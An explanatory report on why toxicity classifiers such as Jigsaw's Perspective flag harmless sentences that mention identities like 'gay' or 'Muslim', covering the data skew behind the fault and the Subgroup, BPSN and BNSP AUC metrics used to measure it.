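# False positives on identity terms in toxicity models, and the AUC metrics used to measure them

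## What is a toxicity score, and what goes wrong with "I am gay"?

A toxicity model is software that reads a text and returns a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely people are to find the text rude or abusive. Publishers and online forums use these scores because they receive far more comments than their moderators can read. The best known model is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered for free since 2017. Within months of the launch, users found that it gave high scores to inoffensive statements such as "I am a gay black woman". The usual explanation, and Jigsaw's own, is that words like "gay" appeared so often in the abusive comments used for training that the model came to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

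An identity term is a word or phrase that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". An identity-term false positive occurs when a model scores or flags a harmless text as toxic because it mentions an identity. In 2019 Jigsaw published three metrics for detecting this fault, Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC, and built a public competition around them. The metrics build on the score, the threshold, the error rate, and a way of counting how often a model puts two comments in the right order, so this report explains those first.

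### What the number stands for

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), the Jigsaw paper that first set out the identity problem, uses this definition, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* keeps it almost unchanged. Because the definition depends on how readers react, Jigsaw asked people to rate comments. For one early body of training data, about 5,000 crowd-workers rated Wikipedia comments, with ten workers rating each comment. The model learned from ratings like these, and Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, described its score as a measure of how similar a comment is to those people have called toxic. For example, "Shut up. You're an idiot!"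 scores 0.9 in Vasserman's *Conversation—AI*, a set of Jigsaw slides from 2019.

A higher toxicity score means that the model rates a comment as more likely to be toxic than one with a lower score, but the score alone doesn't show how likely the comment is to be toxic in a given forum. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), a study of social media, interprets a score of 0.7 as meaning that 7 people in 10 would find the comment toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reject that reading in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a much higher share than in real comment sections. In the Wikipedia test set that Dixon and colleagues used, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. Suppose 0.7 were an exact probability on the half-toxic collection. On a site where one comment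 in ten is toxic, all else being equal, the same comment would have only about a 0.2 chance of being toxic.

### From a score to a decision

The simplest way to use a score is to pick a threshold and treat any comment that scores at or above it as toxic. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for comment software used by newsrooms, describes a typical arrangement, with a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scored above that, the software warned the author and offered a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, the software held it for a moderator to accept or reject. Other operators set different thresholds. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of hate speech in German newspaper comments, cites Perspective's advice to researchers to choose a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 and adjust it to the application.

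An operator can also use the scores to sort comments instead of setting a threshold, so that moderators read the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring comments first. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that announced Perspective, gave the New York Times as its example. The newspaper allowed comments on only about 10% of its articles, and the scores were meant to help its moderators review comments faster.

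With a threshold in place, there are two ways to go wrong. A false positive is a non-toxic comment that the operator flags, and a false negative is a toxic comment that slips through. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments that get flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that do not. Both depend on the threshold. Take four comments, with invented scores:

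| Comment | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot." | toxic | 0.90 |
| "Go back to school, clown." | toxic | 0.60 |
| "My wife and I are both deaf." | non-toxic | 0.70 |
| "The match starts at eight." | non-toxic | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the operator flags only the first comment, so the FPR is 0 out of 2 and the false negative rate is 1 out of 2. At 0.5, the operator also flags the second insult and the sentence about deafness, and the FPR rises to 1 out of 2. An operator could therefore make the same model look clean or biased by changing the threshold.

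AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one, with a tie counted as half. For a small set, it can be calculated by counting pairs. Two toxic and two non-toxic comments make four pairs. "You are an idiot" scores higher than both non-toxic comments, which gives two correct pairs. "Go back to school, clown" scores higher than the comment about the match but lower than the one about deafness, which gives one more. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

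Jigsaw had a practical reason to prefer a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It supplied scores and left the decisions to hundreds of sites, which used different thresholds or none. As Dixon and colleagues observed, users of such models often rank text directly by score, and an error rate at one threshold doesn't cover that use.

### The public cases, 2017 to 2020

The best-known example comes from Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017). Wired had just published a map of online trolling in the United States, based on Perspective scores for 92 million comments. The map ranked Vermont as the most toxic state. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, and Engadget's reporter both typed sentences into Perspective to see which ones it would score as toxic. "I am a man" got the lowest score of the phrases in the article, and "I am a gay black woman"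 got 87%. Of West's sentences about disability and identity, "I am a woman who is deaf" scored highest. Jigsaw replied that Perspective was a work in progress and that it expected false positives. Roberts (2017), in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, repeated the 87% on 7 September of that year, so the score dates from then or earlier.

Jigsaw's own examples, in Vasserman's slides, are three harmless sentences with high scores, including an announcement of a film festival and a dictionary-style definition of the word "Muslim". Vasserman attributes the scores to "a naively trained model" and gives no date for them, so they illustrate what happens without countermeasures and may not come from the public service in 2019.

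In 2020, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decisions, published *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”*. It scored 198 phrases in English, French and German, changing only the words that described the speaker. This is a better design than Engadget's because any difference in score must come from those words.

| Sentence | Score | Source and date | Flagged at 0.8? |
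|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a black sex worker" | 0.89 | Engadget, 2017 | yes |
| "I am a gay black woman" | 0.87 | Engadget, 2017 | yes |
| "I am a black trans woman with HIV" | 0.77 | Engadget, 2017 | no |
| "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." | 0.82 | Vasserman, slides of 2019 | yes |
| "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation." | 0.52 | Vasserman, slides of 2019 | no |
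| "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam." | 0.46 | Vasserman, slides of 2019 | no |
| "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" | 0.32 | AlgorithmWatch, 2020 | no |
| "As a French man, I agree with the previous comment" | 0.03 | AlgorithmWatch, 2020 | no |

Under Coral's default, a commenter who wrote "I am a gay black woman" would have received a toxicity warning, and if she had posted the sentence unchanged, it would have been held for a moderator. Most of the sentences in the table would have been posted without a warning or a hold. The Black woman's comment agreeing with the previous one scored about ten times as high as the French man's, but neither would have triggered a warning at a threshold of 0.8. The difference still matters on a site that sorts comments by score, and to anyone who averages scores across a large body of text.

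Scores also differed widely between languages. AlgorithmWatch tested a short comment in which the speaker tells his story "as a gay man", and it scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. Part of the German score may have little to do with the word "gay", because *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues) later found that Perspective rates German text in general as more toxic. But this cannot fully explain the German results, because German scores also varied the most when the description of the speaker changed.

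These sentences were all hand-picked, so they prove that the fault existed but not how often it affected real comments. Their scores also apply only to the model as it was when they were tested. By August 2019, according to Fortune (2019), Jigsaw was saying that a change in training had reduced the bias for terms such as "gay", "homosexual" and "black". Jigsaw has since replaced the model's whole architecture, and it retrained the model often, without version numbers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a standard collection of test prompts with a newer version, and about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic while 232 went the other way. So the 87% can't be taken as a fact about Perspective today. The drop from 0.87 in 2017 to 0.32 in 2020 doesn't measure an improvement either, because the sentences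 differ.

Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a lesson for developers, recounts that Jigsaw's model performed well on its test data and that the team audited the raters' labels as a precaution, but users later found the false positives anyway. Comments that contain any one identity term are a tiny part of a general test set, so a model can get most of them wrong with little effect on its overall AUC. Developers have to evaluate those comments separately to find such errors.

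### A biased model and an unfair use

Dixon and colleagues distinguished between intended bias, unintended bias and unfairness, and the later metrics depend on this distinction. Every toxicity model is meant to score toxic comments above others, which is its intended bias. A model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. Unfairness is the harm that a particular use of the model does to people.

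The paper's example is a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the threshold, whether or not the comment is toxic. Two websites use this model and get the same inflated scores. The first removes every comment above the threshold, which is unfair to people there because they can hardly discuss any topic in which the word naturally comes up. The second holds all comments for review before publication, and its moderators start with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" are therefore reviewed and published first, which disadvantages everyone else. If the second site published comments in batches, commenters might notice no difference.

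The groups in this definition are based on the identities a comment mentions, not the identity of its author, mostly because comments rarely come with information about who wrote them. A gay man's comment about football is grouped with the comments that contain no identity term, and a bigot's comment about gay men is grouped with the comments about gay men.

Jigsaw's bias metrics describe the model, although I think most readers would expect a "bias metric" to measure harm to people. Describing the model was sensible for a company that supplies scores to sites it does not run. An operator who wants to know whether anyone is being silenced also has to consider what the site does with a high score.

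### How much depended on Perspective

The answer to that question differed from place to place because many organizations used Perspective. The New York Times, Vox Media and the comment company OpenWeb built it into their systems, the comment service Disqus used it, and Engadget named Wikipedia, The Economist and The Guardian as partners. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It works in 18 languages.

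Perspective also became a research tool. Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases and found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 140 used its scores as measurements: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion, and 29 to filter training text for language models. Another 83 tested Perspective itself, usually as a baseline for a new classifier, and 18 critiqued it. The count is probably low, since the team could not obtain 57 of the papers it wanted to read.

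In those 140 papers, an identity-term false positive has different effects from delaying a comment. It makes a community that talks about itself look more hostile than it is. In a training-data filter, it removes harmless text about gay people before a language model can learn from it, and if Perspective is then used to score the finished model, the score does not show this loss.

Jigsaw is shutting Perspective down. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, with no direct help with migration afterwards. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has moved on and that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through the service and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. The datasets include the news-site comments from Jigsaw's competition and the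 artificial test sentences of Dixon and colleagues, so researchers will still be able to compute the identity metrics for Perspective as it was in its last year, but not for the version that gave "I am a gay black woman" 87%.

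## Why do models learn to treat identity words as signs of toxicity?

People who attack gay men online often use the word "gay" to do it. Most other comments don't contain the word because they are about other subjects, such as football or taxes. A large collection of comments can therefore contain many abusive uses of the word and few neutral ones.

A toxicity model learns from such a collection by small corrections. The training program compares the model's score for a comment with the raters' label and adjusts the model's weights to bring the two closer. If a word appears mainly in comments that raters labelled toxic, the corrections teach the model to give higher scores to comments containing that word. Neutral comments with the same word have the opposite effect, but when these are scarce, the word still raises the score overall.

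Ben Hutchinson, a Google engineer, gave much the same explanation at a conference in Sydney, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google reclaiming identity labels to improve machine learning abuse filters* (2019). *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) repeats it and adds that the problem affects anti-racist comments as well as neutral ones. In Google's account, the toxic labels on comments with identity terms were correct, because most of those comments really were toxic. The problem would therefore have arisen even with perfect raters, though prejudiced ones could make it worse.

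### The counts behind "gay"

Dixon and colleagues listed 51 identity terms and searched for them in comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was six times as likely as the average comment to be toxic. Raters labelled 9.6% of all comments toxic, which implies that about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were labelled toxic.

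In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) counted directly in the same corpus and found 868 comments with "gay", 57.4% of them toxic. The table applies the same arithmetic to other terms, and the results are approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance of being toxic | Direct count by Zhang and colleagues |
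|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% | 57.4% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 34.4% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% | |
| Muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% | |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% | 13.1% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% | |

Google's lesson for developers makes a stronger claim, that most comments containing terms for race, religion and gender are toxic. In the Wikipedia corpus, this is true only of "gay" among the terms above. Google may have been describing a different training set. A word can raise a toxicity score even if most comments containing it are not toxic, as long as it appears in a larger share of toxic comments than of other comments.

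Models are also penalized very little for this error during training. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, about 370 of the 159,686 comments in the corpus contain "gay" and are non-toxic. A model that treated every comment containing the word as toxic would be wrong about those 370, or 0.2% of the corpus. Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, which examines short runs of neighbouring words and can in principle tell "I am gay" from an insult. They argued that with so few counterexamples, no error signal forces it to make the distinction.

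### Why short comments fare worst

A simple model shows how length affects the score. Suppose it starts from the base rate of toxicity, 9.6%, and multiplies the odds by a factor for each word. "Gay" is about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones, so it raises the probability to 58%. If the comment also contains three words that are each twice as common in non-toxic comments, they cut the odds by a factor of eight, and the probability falls to about 15%. A long comment about a court ruling on marriage is likely to contain such words, while "I am gay" contains none.

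Models also pick up on comment length. Toxic comments in the Wikipedia corpus tended to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found that their networks were sensitive to this. A short, harmless sentence containing an identity term therefore shares both its length and that term with toxic comments.

### Testing the explanation by changing the data

So far the evidence is a correlation with a plausible explanation. Dixon and colleagues tested that explanation by training the same network on three sets of text. The first, the baseline, was 127,820 Wikipedia comments. The second added 4,620 non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen because they contained the terms with the most skewed counts. The third, a control, added 4,620 passages picked at random from the articles instead. They trained each version ten times because two runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models.

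The passages for the second set lowered each skewed term's toxic share to the base rate within each range of comment length. By a rough calculation from Zhang and colleagues' counts, "gay" alone needed about 3,500 passages. Nobody had labelled the articles for toxicity, so the team assumed they were harmless. Raters checked 1,000 passages and found 99.5% of them harmless.

An ordinary test set was of little use for measuring the result. The one at hand had 31,866 comments, which at the corpus's rates means about 160 with "gay" and ten with "bisexual". The team therefore wrote toxic and non-toxic phrases with a gap in them and filled the gap with each identity term in turn. This produced a template test set of 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. With X for the identity term, the phrases include:

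| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| "I am X" | non-toxic |
| "I am a X person, ask me anything" | non-toxic |
| "X people are just like everyone else" | non-toxic |
| "I hate all X" | toxic |
| "X people are gross and universally terrible" | toxic |

Because every term goes into the same phrases, a difference in scores between "gay" and "Canadian" has to come from the terms. But the sentences are artificial. They are short, and the bias is likely to be worst in short sentences. The result also depends on which phrases the researchers happened to write. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), which reuses five of these templates, argues that using templates to measure social bias is unreliable in general.

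To sum up the errors, Dixon and colleagues defined the false positive equality difference. It takes the FPR for each term, measures its distance from the FPR on the whole template set, and adds up the distances:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR for term t|, summed over all terms t

In an invented example, three terms have FPRs of 50%, 10% and 0%, and the overall FPR is 20%. The distances from the overall rate are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so the total is 0.6. A model that treats all terms alike gets 0, but so does a model that flags everything, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, so the total needs to be read alongside a measure of accuracy. Calculating it also requires a threshold, and for each model the team used the score at which the false positive and false negative rates on the ordinary test set were equal.

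| Training data | Published total | Total per run | AUC, template set | AUC, ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | 74.13 | 7.4 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
| Plus random passages | 77.72 | 7.8 | 0.946 | 0.957 |
| Plus passages with identity terms | 52.94 | 5.3 | 0.960 | 0.959 |

The published totals are too large for a single model, because each of the 51 terms can add at most 1. Zhang and colleagues reprint the first and last totals as 7.413 and 5.294 and describe their results as averages of ten runs, so the original totals are evidently sums over ten runs. If so, the average term's FPR was about 15 percentage points from the overall rate in the baseline and 11 points after the treatment. The total fell by 29% whether the runs are summed or averaged.

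The control did no better than the baseline, so the improvement came from adding non-toxic text that contained the identity terms, not just from adding more text or more encyclopedia text. *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared three runs of each version on a different measure and found the control about twice as biased as the baseline. These differences were barely visible on the ordinary test set, where AUC changed by 0.001 between the baseline and the treated model.

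Zhang and colleagues got a similar result without adding any text. They weighted the training comments so that identity terms and labels became statistically unrelated. If comment length is ignored, their formula would make a non-toxic comment with "gay" count about 13 times as much as a toxic one. On the Wikipedia corpus, the weighting cut the equality difference by 35%. They then trained a different network on Civil Comments, the corpus of about 1.8 million news-site comments from Jigsaw's competition. There the total equality difference fell by 97%, from 3.088 to 0.085, while AUC on the template set rose from 0.993 to 0.999. Before the weighting, their model had also missed toxic sentences containing "straight".

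I think this is the better evidence that skewed counts are a cause, because the comments stayed the same and only their weights changed. The difference between the two corpora is harder to explain, but one likely reason is size. Weighting can make 370 neutral comments about gay people count for more, but it can't make them more varied.

### What remains after balancing

In the Wikipedia experiment, 71% of the measured difference remained after the passages were added. Part of the reason may be that an encyclopedia article about gay history doesn't sound like someone talking about himself in a comment thread. A model may learn that encyclopedic prose is harmless without learning that "I'm gay" is harmless too. To collect more of these self-descriptions, Google set up stalls at Pride events in Sydney, Auckland and San Francisco during 2018 and invited people to write down how they describe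 themselves and those they love.

The way researchers collect training text can produce the skew. Hate speech is rare in a random sample, so researchers search for it by keyword or go to places where it is common, as Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They took their own data from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. On each collection, they trained a classifier built on BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of general text. The classifiers detect hate speech, which is a narrower target than toxicity.

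They then ran the Gab classifier on 12,500 New York Times articles, chosen to contain 25 group names such as "Muslim" and "black". Apart from quotations, the articles should have contained no hate speech, yet the classifier flagged 22% of them. One sentence it wrongly flagged was about ethnic violence between Africans.

To find out whether the names were responsible, the team first measured how much each word contributed to the classifier's score. They masked the word, recorded how the score changed, and averaged the change over many contexts generated by a language model, so that the result did not depend on one sentence. Nearly half of the 20 words that contributed most were slurs, but the list also included "jews", "islam", "mosques", "mexican" and "muslim". The team then deleted the 25 names from both the training and the test text. The share of articles flagged fell from 22% to 10%,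 but the share of hateful posts caught also fell, from 67% to 60%.

So roughly half of the false positives depended on the group names, and the rest must have come from other words or from applying a model trained on Gab posts to newspaper articles. The Stormfront classifier, by contrast, flagged only about 8% of a smaller set of articles, and deleting the names made almost no difference. How much a model relies on group names evidently depends on its training data.

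### Associations that come with the words

Overrepresentation in toxic comments doesn't easily explain the false positives on "bisexual". In the Wikipedia corpus, the word was rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall, and the training set would have contained about 40 comments with it, perhaps one of them toxic. Yet "bisexual" comes second in Dixon and colleagues' chart of false positive rates, which seems to run from the worst term to the best. It follows "queer" and precedes "transgender", "lesbian" and "gay".

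A likely explanation is that the word's associations came from elsewhere. Many text models start from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so whatever a model learns about "gay" partly carries over to "bisexual". Zhang and colleagues, who used Dixon's published code, started all their models from pre-made GloVe embeddings. If Dixon's original models did the same, "bisexual" could have inherited its score from words with similar embeddings.

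Some of the bias may also come from the embeddings. ConceptNet's blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* argued that Perspective's early scores simply reproduced the prejudices in standard embeddings. "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4%, while "Hello, my name is Shaniqua" scored 21%. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 9%, and the same sentence with "Mexican" scored 29%. A neutral sentence about Islam scored 66%, compared with 37% for one about Christianity.

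These examples fit that theory, but they also fit others. Raters had labelled 21.6% of the Wikipedia comments with "Mexican" as toxic, so skewed counts could explain the food example. The name examples may reflect how often each name appears in the training data. A model trained on many harmless comments containing "Emily" learns to lower the score for that name, but it has little basis for lowering the score of a rare name below its default. A test of this explanation would need rare names from several ethnic groups, including rare white names.

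Zhang and colleagues have firmer evidence, although it concerns gender and sexist tweets. With ordinary embeddings, their model's false positive equality difference was 0.147. It fell to 0.049 with embeddings from which other researchers had removed gender associations, to 0.047 when the training tweets were balanced by swapping male and female words, and to 0.008 with both changes. Both the embeddings and the labelled tweets seem to contribute to the bias. I would not rely on the exact figures, because AUC on the template sentences was only 0.673 with ordinary embeddings and fell to 0.624 with the altered ones, and a model that discriminates less between sentences of any kind can look fairer for that reason alone.

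### Does pretraining change the picture?

Since about 2019, developers have mostly built toxicity classifiers by fine-tuning, which means further training a language model such as BERT on labelled comments. BERT has already been trained on far more text than any toxicity corpus contains. It could have learned hostile uses of identity words from that text, but it could also have learned that "gay" has many ordinary uses.

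Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the bias carries over from pretraining to fine-tuning in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that curating the fine-tuning data was more promising. But simple changes to how often terms and labels occur together in that data had no effect on a pretrained model.

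In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) ran similar tests with BERT and the Wikipedia comments. The share of toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data explained more of the differences between terms than BERT's prior associations did. But when they deleted the comments that mentioned a term, the bias went away only in a version of BERT with no pretraining. The pretrained version still classed the single word "gay" as toxic. They claim in the abstract that slight changes to the fine-tuning data have a significant effect, but they didn't find this for toxicity.

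I don't think the deletion result undermines Dixon's account. Deleting comments leaves the model with no evidence about the word, so it falls back on what it learned from the web, whereas Dixon and colleagues supplied evidence that the word is harmless. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) also directly supports the idea that some of the bias is in the language model. It describes an experiment that first trains a model to be less biased on one task and then fine-tunes it on another without further precautions. According to the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), the benefit carries over but is smaller than that of reducing bias directly on the final task.

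Pretrained models still use identity words as signs of toxicity. *UNMASK* (2026) looked for shortcuts in BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, after fine-tuning on Civil Comments, and measured how strongly each shortcut affected the predictions. In both models, terms for sexual orientation had nearly three-quarters of the effect of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". This shows that the models rely on the terms, but it does not measure how often they produce false positives, since a model that relies on "gay" will often correctly flag abusive comments containing the word.

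*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) comes closest to repeating Dixon's experiment on newer language models. It trains probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal numbers, to detect toxicity in Civil Comments. When mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people went together with toxicity in the training data, the probes that detected toxicity best ranked harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. When the researchers broke that link in the training data, only a small shift remained.

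## What do Subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC measure?

A model that has learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity gives higher scores to most comments containing the word, whether they are insulting or harmless. A metric for this fault should change when the scores of a whole group of comments rise, and it should work for sites that use different thresholds or none. Error rates depend on the threshold. An AUC calculated within one group avoids that problem, but it stays the same when all the group's scores rise by the same amount.

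Invented scores for fourteen comments illustrate both problems. Six of the comments mention a given identity and form the subgroup. The other eight don't mention it and form the background.

| | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Subgroup | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.65, 0.5, 0.3 |

Within each row, every toxic comment scores higher than every non-toxic one. But the subgroup's scores are higher overall, as they would be if the model treated the identity term as mildly insulting.

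### Error rates change with the threshold

| Threshold | Subgroup: non-toxic comments flagged | Background: non-toxic comments flagged | Subgroup: toxic comments missed | Background: toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

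At a threshold of 0.5, the FPR is 2/3 for the subgroup and 0 for the background, which looks like severe bias. At 0.7, both rates are 0 with the same model and scores. The shift still causes errors at 0.7, because a threshold high enough to avoid flagging the harmless subgroup comments misses half of the toxic background comments. No threshold classifies all fourteen comments correctly, because the background needs one above 0.3 and no higher than 0.4, while the subgroup needs one above 0.65 and no higher than 0.8.

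*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, points out that the false positive equality difference, which Dixon and colleagues used to compare their training sets, has the same weakness. The equal-error threshold they chose is reasonable for comparing models, but the result is of little use to a site that flags comments at 0.8.

### An AUC for each group misses the shift

AUC needs no threshold, but calculating it separately for each group doesn't reveal the bias in the example. The subgroup and the background both have an AUC of 1.0, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and adding 0.2 to every score in a group doesn't change their order.

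Dixon and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated model and three sets of comments, containing the words "tall", "average" and "short". The model gives much higher scores to comments with "short", whether or not they are toxic. The AUC is 0.93 within each set but only 0.79 on the three sets combined, because harmless comments with "short" score higher than many toxic comments with the other words. The lower figure is a warning, but it doesn't show which word is responsible, and a model that was poor at recognising insults could also get 0.79.

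The same mistake has come up in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether people will reoffend. When ProPublica accused it of racial bias, citing differences in error rates, its maker Equivant replied, among other things, that its AUC was similar for Black and white people. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained their own model on the COMPAS data and found AUCs of 0.74 for Black people and 0.70 for white people, so on that measure the model worked slightly better for Black people. They then compared pairs of people across the two groups. When the Black person had not reoffended and the white person had reoffended violently, the model ranked the Black person as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, it ranked the pair correctly 81% of the time.

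### Pinned AUC, the first attempt

Jigsaw's first solution was a metric called pinned AUC. For each identity, Dixon and colleagues combined two samples of equal size, one of comments mentioning the identity and one reflecting the whole collection, and calculated the AUC on the combined set. If the model scores the group's comments like all the others, pinned AUC should be close to the overall AUC. If it scores them too high, harmless comments from the group outrank toxic comments from the other sample, and pinned AUC falls. In the simulation, pinned AUC was 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short", so the metric correctly identified "short".

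*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a later paper by the same team, explains that pinned AUC can hide bias when the mix of toxic and non-toxic comments in the test set isn't carefully controlled. Suppose someone removed half of the non-toxic "gay" sentences from the template test set, so that two-thirds of the remaining "gay" sentences were toxic. The same model's pinned AUC for "gay" could go up, making the model look less biased, because the test would contain fewer of the sentences it gets wrong.

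The reason lies in the pairs that AUC counts. Each of the two comments in a pair can come from the subgroup or from the background, so there are four kinds of pair. Let *p* be the share of the toxic comments in the mixture that mention the identity, and *q* the same share among the non-toxic comments. The chance of drawing each kind of pair follows from *p* and *q*, and pinned AUC is the average of four separate AUCs, weighted by those chances:

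pinned AUC = *pq* × (subgroup toxic against subgroup non-toxic)
 + *p*(1 − *q*) × (subgroup toxic against background non-toxic)
 + (1 − *p*)*q* × (background toxic against subgroup non-toxic)
 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) × (background toxic against background non-toxic)

Kallus and Zhou prove that AUC can be split this way for any division into groups. Identity-term false positives mainly affect the third line, which compares toxic background comments with non-toxic subgroup comments. But the weight on that line depends on how many toxic and non-toxic comments the test set contains.

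In the original template set, half of all sentences and half of those with "gay" are toxic, so *p* and *q* are both about 1/2 and each of the four AUCs has a weight of a quarter. After the removal, *p* is 4/7 and *q* is 2/5.

| Kind of pair | Weight, half of "gay" sentences toxic | Weight, two-thirds toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup toxic, subgroup non-toxic | 25% | 23% |
| Subgroup toxic, background non-toxic | 25% | 34% |
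| Background toxic, subgroup non-toxic | 25% | 17% |
| Background toxic, background non-toxic | 25% | 26% |

The change in weights alone raises pinned AUC. If the model ordered 48% of the pairs in the third row correctly and the other three kinds of pair perfectly, pinned AUC would be 0.87 with the first set of weights and 0.91 with the second.

The 2017 results are still valid because Dixon and colleagues tested on templates designed to give every term the same mix of toxic and non-toxic sentences. When they added Wikipedia passages to their training data, the differences between terms in pinned AUC shrank by 36%.

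In real comments, the toxic share varies with the group mentioned. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the three replacement metrics, reports that raters labelled 8% of all comments in Civil Comments toxic, compared with 13.7% of those mentioning women and 28.4% of those mentioning gay people. With these shares, the pairs that reveal false positives would make up 18% of pinned AUC for women and only 10% for gay people. If a model got 60% of those pairs right for each group and made no other mistakes, its pinned AUC would be 0.93 for women and 0.96 for gay people, so the same fault would look smaller for the group with the higher toxic share.

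*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* still presented pinned AUC in 2022 as a way to rank groups, with the lowest value marking the group the model is most biased against. On Civil Comments, this method could easily rank the groups in the wrong order.

Pinned AUC has another problem that balanced data wouldn't solve. It can be the same for a model that scores harmless comments about a group too high and a model that scores abuse of the group too low, even though a developer would need to fix them in opposite ways.

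### The three metrics

Borkan and colleagues avoid averaging by reporting three of the four AUCs separately for each identity. They leave out the AUC for background pairs, which involves no comments about the identity.

Let AUC(T, N) be the AUC for a set T of toxic comments and a set N of non-toxic ones. D⁺ and D⁻ are the toxic and non-toxic comments in the background, and G⁺ and G⁻ are those in the subgroup. "Positive" means toxic, as in a positive test result.

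| Metric | Definition | In words | Error that a low value predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | AUC(G⁺, G⁻) | How often a toxic comment about the identity outscores a non-toxic comment about it | The model confuses toxic and non-toxic comments about the identity, so either error is possible |
| BPSN AUC | AUC(D⁺, G⁻) | How often a toxic background comment outscores a non-toxic comment about the identity | False positives in the subgroup |
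| BNSP AUC | AUC(G⁺, D⁻) | How often a toxic comment about the identity outscores a non-toxic background comment | False negatives in the subgroup |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive". The two are easy to mix up, and Vasserman's slides put the BPSN heading above an explanation of what BNSP AUC detects. Google's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019), a programming exercise that calculates all three AUCs on Civil Comments, calls BPSN AUC "negative cross AUC" and BNSP AUC "positive cross AUC", naming each after the class of its subgroup examples.

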